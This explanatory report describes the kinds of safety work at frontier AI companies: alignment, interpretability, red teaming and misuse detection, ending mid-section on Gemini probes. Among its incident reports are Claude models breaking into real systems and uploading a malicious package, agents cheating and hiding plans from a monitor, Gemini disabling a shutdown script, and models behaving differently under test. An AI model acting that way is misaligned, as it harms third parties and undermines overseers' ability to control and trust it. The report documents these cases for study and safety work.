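# Types of safety work inside frontier AI developers

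## What safety work does a frontier AI company do, and how can its parts be told apart?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a contract, whereas most older AI programs did only one. The best-known developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Microsoft and Meta also train such models.

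A California law of September 2025 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The computing threshold will probably become outdated quickly, and the state's technology department must review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

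Frontier AI companies do seven broad kinds of work to keep their models from causing harm. Alignment researchers try to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain what it does and why. Frontier-risk assessors measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons. Red teams attack or stress-test a system to find its failures before others do. Trust and safety staff set and enforce the rules on how people may use a product. Responsible-AI groups work on fairness, privacy, user harm and social effects, usually under the company's published principles, while policy staff deal with governments and legislation. Review committees consider the other groups' findings, then approve, refuse or set conditions.

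### The life of a model

These kinds of work happen at different stages of a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides that life into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring after release. In practice the stages overlap, and developers repeat some of them many times.

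Pre-training is the first and largest training run. For weeks or months, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so safety rules often cover how to guard them. Safety work can start before this run, when people filter the data to remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

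The result is a base model. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it behaves. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they do not. The reward can come from human ratings, from an automatic check, such as whether code works, or from a second AI that scores answers against written principles. *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford course slides (Stamos, 2026), attributes this last method to Anthropic. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

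Developers alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Many tests measure only how good the model is. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help cause severe harm, and its result has consequences under the company's frontier safety framework, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required protections. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger duties when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently than in real use.

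The next step is the release decision, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as deciding whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. A company can give access to a small group of testers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. It may support its decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. It normally also publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which reports the model's tests, risks and protections. In California, a card that includes the required information satisfies the legal duty to publish a transparency report.

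During deployment, people use the model, usually as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. At this stage, the company relies on safeguards, which are measures that reduce harm from a deployed model. They include classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests or answers), monitoring and account bans. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, and staff apply what they learn from it to later versions.

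Safety staff can now affect decisions about a model well before anyone outside the company has heard of it, rather than only at a single check just before release. Companies use their own models before the public does, and a capable model can do damage during that internal use too. California's law accordingly covers decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

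### Functions and teams

A function is a kind of work defined by its task and output, whichever team does it. A team is a named group on a company's organisation chart, and its mandate is the work and decisions the company has formally assigned to it. A team may perform one function, several, or part of one.

In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), automated red teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. Misuse means a person using the model to cause harm, while misalignment means the model acting against human intentions. The team's work therefore involves red teaming, trust and safety, and alignment. The team works alongside a larger organisation called Safeguards, which according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) includes experts in policy,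 enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

A company can also break up a safety team but keep doing its work. OpenAI broke up the group that had assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Senior people inside the teams that ship the product now judge those risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI has not named them, so it is harder for outsiders to find out who does this work.

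*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies a scheme, common in banking, that divides risk management into three roles. The people who build a product manage its risks, a separate group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors report independently to the board. Schuett saw no public sign in 2022 that AI companies had adopted the scheme, and found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk in any industry.

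The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI divides safety work in a similar way. Under its safety chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, companies assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Job titles appear only as examples. The one firm separation is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development.

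Both schemes help identify who is accountable for a risk, but they are less useful for telling the kinds of safety work apart. An alignment researcher and an interpretability researcher could be in the same line of defence, under the same executive, and do quite different work.

### Four questions that separate the functions

We can tell apart the types of safety work at a frontier AI company by the harm each addresses, the stage of the model's life at which it happens, what it produces, and which decision that output informs.

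Stamos sorts AI harms by cause. A system may pursue the wrong goals, it may malfunction, a person may use it as a weapon, or damage may emerge from millions of people adopting it at once. This sorting is helpful but limited, because one harm can have two causes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company planned protections both against criminals using the model to attack computers and against the model attacking computers without authorisation. Trust and safety staff deal mainly with the criminals, and alignment researchers with the model.

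Stage and output narrow things further. A training method, a test report and a banned account are hard to confuse with one another.

The decision is the most revealing of the four and the hardest to establish from outside. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on red teamers' experiences, warns that red teaming can become a formality, with resources going to compliance instead of finding real risks. A report that can stop a launch may look the same as one that nobody has to read before launch, and outsiders can seldom check which it is. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

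The table gives typical answers. Real teams often straddle rows, and people disagree about whether some of this work counts as safety at all.

| Function | Which harm? | At which stage? | What does it produce? | Which decision does it feed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | The model acts against its developers' or users' intentions | Mainly post-training; also choice of training data, and monitoring | Training methods, behaviour tests, monitors | How to train the model; whether it is fit for internal use or release |
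| Interpretability | Mostly misalignment, though the tools can serve against misuse | Any time after training has begun | Papers, analysis tools, detectors that read internal activity | Often none directly; sometimes whether to trust a test, or which detector to run |
| Frontier-risk assessment | Severe harm from biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, or from loss of control | During training and before release | Capability results, judgements about thresholds | Which protections the framework requires; whether work may continue |
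| Red teaming | Any harm that an attack or an unusual situation can bring out | Before release, with repeats afterwards | Working attacks, reports of failures | What to repair; whether the safeguards are strong enough |
| Trust and safety | Misuse by customers and other users | Integration, deployment, monitoring | Usage rules, classifiers, investigations, bans | Who may use the product, and for what |
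| Responsible AI and policy | Unfairness, loss of privacy, harm to users, effects on society | From product design to long after release | Principles, impact reviews, studies of use, positions on law | Product design, launch conditions, public commitments |
| Review committees | All of the above, as staff report them | Before release; sometimes before more training or internal use | Approvals, refusals, conditions | The release decision itself |

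Frontier-risk assessment and red teaming are easy to confuse. Frontier-risk assessors try to draw out a model's full ability to learn how much it can do, while red teamers look for ways its protections fail. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, but Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a problem is poor evidence that the risk is low.

### An illustration: a model that may help with cyberattacks

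The following illustration does not describe any one company's procedure, but its real details come mostly from OpenAI's work on Astra. Suppose a developer is partway through building a model and suspects it could help people break into computers.

Frontier-risk assessors would first test whether the model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They would then have experts use it to attack well-defended systems, and compare the results with the framework's threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of this kind. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met the highest threshold in its framework, called Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that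 Astra did meet that threshold.

A review committee would decide whether development could continue in the meantime, and with what security measures. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

Alignment researchers would train the model to respect limits on what it may touch, then tempt it to break them. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises that tempted them to take a shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

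Interpretability researchers would look for patterns in a model's internal activity that appear when it writes attack code. A reliable pattern can become an activation classifier, a detector that monitors this activity while the model works. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists work on training such detectors to interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time.

Red teamers would still try to get attack code out of the model with jailbreaks, and would report each one that worked to the people who can fix it. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, so the classifiers and monitors around the model are still needed to catch what it misses.

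Responsible-AI and policy staff would ask who loses if the restrictions are too broad. Here, the losers are mainly defenders, who need the same skills to find flaws before criminals do. These staff would also brief governments and help draft the terms of access. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later, and it acknowledged that its checks would sometimes block legitimate work.

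The committee would then meet again to decide on the release. It might refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as restricted access and extra monitoring. If the company releases the model, it publishes the system card at the same time and may update it later. For example, OpenAI (2026) added new alignment results to Astra's system card nearly three weeks after launch.

After that, the work passes largely to trust and safety. Suppose a classifier flags a customer who seems to be probing a hospital's network. Investigators would read the activity, work out what the customer was attempting and, if the evidence allows, who they were, and then close the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes much the same sequence for misuse of Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, adds that the company used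 what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed intelligence to the authorities. The red team could also try the banned customer's methods on the next model.

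## What do alignment teams do?

Alignment teams do three different jobs. Some researchers focus on future models, especially on how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. Others change the post-training of current models so that the next release is less likely to deceive people or ignore their instructions. The third job is writing down how a model should behave, though at OpenAI policy specialists outside the alignment team do part of this work.

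The jobs depend on one another. A company can't train a model towards behaviour it hasn't described, or reward good answers it can't recognise. But the jobs require different skills, and a company can do one well while neglecting another.

### Supervising a more capable model

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the company's main group working directly on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, as Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Rohin Shah heads the team.

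Google DeepMind's alignment team works on "amplified oversight", which looks for ways for weak supervisors to train strong models well. A newer area, Deep Alignment, focuses on training Gemini. Other researchers test whether models misbehave, or study how to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A more theoretical group studies how to infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour, and has proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. The team also has an interpretability group and contributes to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Over two years, it advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research.

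Amplified oversight is meant to address a weakness in post-training, which is that rewarding good answers only works if someone can recognise them. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Even expert players did not see at first how good the move was. It is more worrying when a bad answer looks good to everyone who checks it.

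Most of the team's effort on this problem goes into debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer so that a weaker judge can decide whether to trust it. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the opponent picks the claim it thinks is wrong. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough to judge. A dishonest debater can defeat the method by splitting an easy problem into many hard ones, because the opponent may then be sure there is a flaw but unable to find it.

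DeepMind's researchers have proposed a variant, prover-estimator debate, to deal with this. Instead of picking out the bad claim, the opponent gives a probability for each claim, and the first debater has to say which probability is unreasonable. A dishonest debater has obscured its argument so thoroughly that even it cannot do this. Shah and Farquhar describe the variant as progress on the problem, not a solution. The team has not yet published its recent experiments on debate.

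In a DeepMind study of fact-checking, people judged AI answers much more accurately when an AI gave them evidence. But adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust it too much and reduce their overall accuracy.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes the model's incentive to learn tricks that take several steps, rather than trying to make the supervisor better at catching them.

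Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose a first step that maximises r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step. If it writes feeble tests, its program will pass them easily. The later reward then reinforces the feeble tests, and the model learns to write more of them. Under MONA, training would go as follows:

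1. The model writes the tests.
2. An overseer rates how useful the tests look for the rest of the task. This rating is the approval, a₁. The model's score for the step is r₁ + a₁, and nothing that happens later can change it.
3. The model writes the program and receives r₂ + a₂ for that step alone.
4. Training adjusts each step using only its own score, so a program that passes does nothing to reinforce the tests that let it through.

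Even if the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are weak, the model gains nothing by weakening them, because the benefit would have come later. The training is called "myopic" because it ignores later benefits. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer can look ahead, so the model can still learn long plans.

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee. Go experts rating AlphaGo one move at a time would probably have given Move 37 a low rating. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from learning a trick that increases its reward within a single step.

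### Changing the current product

For years, DeepMind's alignment team mostly avoided this kind of work because improving the current Gemini took a lot of effort and the problems seemed poor analogies for future risks. It preferred conceptual methods that it thought could scale to superhuman AI. By July 2026, the team was focusing "more on landing things in production", according to Shah and Farquhar.

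The team gives three reasons for working on aligning current models. First, today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them should carry over. Second, some early choices may be hard to undo. For example, current models tend to reason in language that people can read, and developers could lose this useful property through careless training. Third, if the next few Gemini models end up driving AI research themselves, they are the ones the team needs to align.

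Deep Alignment researchers choose projects they expect to generalise to later systems, then work with the Gemini teams to apply the results to the product. They have studied which parts of post-training shape Gemini's safety and why simple filters on its training examples fail. They have also tried to instil good principles in models by training them on specially written documents.

Changing Gemini is difficult because the company has to produce a single set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints, Shah explained in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. The model must follow instructions, speak many languages and run fast, among other things, and a change meant to improve safety can unpredictably make any of these worse. The company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are much easier to update, but they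 cannot fix every problem.

Researchers can also reverse their opinions about the right change. Shah recalled that, two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to the pre-training data so that models would get better at helping with it. Researchers now lean towards filtering it out, because a model that reads a lot about malicious AI might adopt that persona, and a misaligned model could learn how to evade the protections.

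As a result, the team needs different people. Shah said it had plenty of ideas but too few people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", work that involves more software engineering and less machine-learning research.

The shift to production work has a drawback if its main assumption is wrong. Methods that work on Gemini may fail on a model that can fool its supervisors, and Wiblin and Shah discussed why success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. The older objection that product work takes up researchers' time also still applies. The team has kept some of its theoretical work, including debate, so it does not rely entirely on the assumption. The change seems reasonable to the extent that near-future models will do much of the later research, because even an elegant method offers no protection if it is never applied to those models.

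### Writing down how a model should behave

OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, in 2024. Its main readers are people, not models, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The spec lets users tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or what the company intended.

Much of the Spec deals with conflicting instructions. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from a developer building on the model, or from a user, and a "chain of command" determines which take priority. No one can override a few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Most of the other rules are defaults, so the model should not normally insult people, but it may if a user asks for a roast. The Spec also includes short examples of how the model should respond. In one, someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company,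 and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. Much of their work is simplifying decisions that other teams have already made.

One such team is Model Policy, part of OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation. Here "policy" means rules for the model's answers, not government relations. OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager* describes a role for an expert in chemistry, biology or biosecurity who decides where to draw the line between legitimate science and dangerous help. The manager sorts chemical and biological risks into detailed categories, which colleagues use in training data, tests and monitoring.

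Writing a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it. The Model Spec usually describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave up to three months ahead, so current models may not yet be trained to follow all of it. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measures how well models follow the Spec.

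In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It also dropped most of its style rules and admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

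In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version fundamentally similar to the old one. His main complaint is that many new examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with hard cases. He also regrets the loss of lines about loving humanity and being curious, which he does not regard as matters of style.

Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October rewrite may have widened that difference. OpenAI defends explicit text by arguing that intelligence alone cannot settle conflicts between values and that people cannot debate unwritten rules. But it accepts that rules will never cover everything and that more autonomous models will also need good dispositions.

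### The teams at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Alignment team works on the risks of AI models and on ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Anthropic divides this work into two branches. People in alignment training develop methods, datasets and practice environments for training Claude. They also research the ideal persona for an AI assistant and try to build it into the model, so work on Claude's character is part of the alignment team's job. People in evaluation and oversight test the models and build safety structures around them.

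OpenAI spreads similar work over more teams. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, its Alignment team aims to develop techniques that improve as models become more capable, and ways for people to express what they want and supervise the result. Within that team, the Alignment Science group trains models to understand what a user intends, act on it, check their own work and report what went wrong. One of its methods, called confessions, trains a model to admit shortcomings after it answers. Another group, Alignment Oversight, studies how to supervise and correct much more intelligent systems, and builds oversight tools that OpenAI already uses.

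Some OpenAI teams do alignment work without having "alignment" in their names. In Safety Systems, the Agent Safety team trains agents to stay aligned with users' intent, as described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. The Safety Oversight Research team, also in Safety Systems, works on supervising frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*. All of the company's safety teams have reported to its vice president of research and safety since July 2026, according to The Next Web.

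The Alignment team recruits research scientists and engineers with a doctorate or equivalent experience, in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Applicants need to know how to build large machine-learning systems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* posting also mentions competitive programming and mathematics contests as good preparation. The advertised base salary for the general alignment role is $295,000 to $500,000, compared with $207,000 to $295,000 for the model policy manager.

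Anthropic also brings in researchers through fellowships and joint projects. One example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of automated alignment research. Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish alignment research and use it in their own products. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a recent OpenAI method for finding unknown kinds of misbehaviour by studying how users respond to the model. Anthropic's team has published a theory of why training tends to produce human-like assistants. Both companies also now publish accounts of their own models' misbehaviour. OpenAI's list of releases includes a framework for reporting misalignment, published with six initial reports.

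### Testing models and investigating incidents

Before releasing a model, alignment researchers test whether it tends to deceive people, sabotage work or overstep its instructions. These alignment assessments, unlike dangerous-capability evaluations, measure what a model is inclined to do. Shah told Wiblin that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, but a small change in post-training can greatly alter a model's inclinations. He therefore wants some tests before every launch, although he thinks safety advocates put too much weight on pre-release testing in general. For instance, DeepMind checks whether a model will incite violence or help write a suicide note, and does not launch it if the results are bad enough.

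One common tool is Petri, an open-source program that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. DeepMind has built its own version, Gram, which focuses on sabotage and uses more realistic scenarios. DeepMind also bases tests on real situations from deployment, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish from real use.

A model may behave worse when it suspects a test. Gemini sometimes did, because it took the exercise for a test of strategic skill. Shah and Farquhar doubt that their realistic tests would catch a very competent schemer, though the tests might catch an early one.

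If the tests miss something, alignment researchers may have to work out afterwards what went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

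In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI (the public repository for most Python software) and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first largely took that reasoning at face value. In July it described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

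Investigators of the Mythos 5 incident used several methods to look for evidence beyond what the model said. They edited the evidence available to the model and reran it from particular points in the incident. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Interpretability work gave weak further evidence that the model's stated certainty did not match its internal state.

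Anthropic diagnosed biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

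Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real case.

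The investigation did not find a single root cause, but it informed training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome of an investigation into its own model, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate inquiry.

The incidents also show how hard it is to write the right rule in advance. The new Model Spec requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects. His objection is serious for a hacking exercise, because the break-in is the intended effect and the rule therefore doesn't cover it.

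### Can AI agents do alignment research?

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do part of an alignment researcher's job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, jailbreaks, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The agents worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

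For each failure, some agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and send it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

The score for each public test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

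(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five such tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

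The agents improved the models on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the search used only one test, the results did not generalise.

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. These people had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the human ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150 an hour.

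Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of that advantage was luck, and researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to disguise forbidden plans so the monitor wouldn't catch them. None of the cheating attempts were included in the reported results. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring.

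In a further experiment that came closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

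Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people then refine the best methods. This would let agents take over much of the trial and error in post-training. People would still have to deal with failures that nobody has thought to test for, at least for now, because agents would have no score to improve. For example, before the break-ins, Anthropic had no test for the situation that led Claude to attack real systems. More methods would not help DeepMind's alignment team much either, because it already has more good ideas than it can put into Gemini.

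## Is interpretability a safety function or basic science?

A developer can record every number its model computes between the prompt and the answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean.

Some interpretability work is a safety function because it helps people detect misalignment, catch misuse or decide whether to release a model. Other work is basic science, which aims at understanding and succeeds if it discovers something true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out both scientific and engineering goals for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations of its parts. Whether interpretability is a safety function or basic science therefore depends more on the project than on the team.

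Some people regard basic interpretability research as safety work in itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers cannot predict or rule out harmful behaviour in models whose mechanisms they don't understand. But a discovery can be a long way from informing a decision. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. This finding doesn't help anyone decide whether to launch the next Claude, though it might one day help people judge when to trust a model's account of itself.

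### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector, a long list of numbers.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works like this:

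1. Researchers collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. They run the prompts through the model and save the activations from one layer near the middle. Token 1 gives the vector x₁, token 2 gives x₂, and so on.
3. They train the probe, which consists of a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in the vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for the token, written w·x. The score for a prompt of n tokens is the average, (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n. Training adjusts the weights until attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. The model itself does not change.
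4. They use a separate set of prompts to choose a threshold.
5. When the model is in use, the probe scores each new prompt. If the score is above the threshold, the company can step in instead of letting the model answer as usual.

Probes add little to the cost of running a service because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request could double that cost.

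A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what researchers already know to look for. A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain some information, but not that this information affects the model's behavior.

### Sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's change of course

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. Researchers developed them because a model's neurons, its individual computing units, seemed too confusing to study directly. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons will store unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

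A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate a model's activations into features. It learns a large dictionary of features, perhaps 131,000, and rebuilds the activations using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one to extract many understandable features from a very small language model.

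DeepMind's interpretability group spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Nobody knew how accurate the autoencoders had to be to be useful, so the group tested them on a practical task.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the detectors on kinds of prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The researchers expected detectors built on autoencoders to do well here, because a detector that uses a few clear concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

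The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder than on the originals, so the autoencoders were probably discarding relevant information.

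The autoencoders did help the group find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect this kind of flaw about as well.

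Smith and colleagues at DeepMind moved most of their effort away from autoencoders after the method failed on one task and other researchers found negative results when using it to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour. The failed task alone would not have changed their course. The group still considers autoencoders useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

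The group described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, then find a proxy task they can use to measure progress on today's models. They try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising.

Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior doesn't require looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they clarified that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using interpretability tools.

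The group says this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and it doesn't much care what the team is called. Shah and Farquhar explain that it has since built agents that compare two versions of a model and report how their behaviour differs. DeepMind's alignment researchers have already used these agents to check the effects of their training methods. The group is also preparing for future models that may not reason in readable language.

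### The probes in Gemini

Google now uses probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Long prompts were a particular problem during development. A simple linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens has almost no effect on the score.

For their main experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well even though it was trained only on short ones. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

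Real attacks are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many innocent users. The researchers therefore counted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose the threshold. The table compares their probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to classify the prompts. The overall error in the table uses the same weighting.

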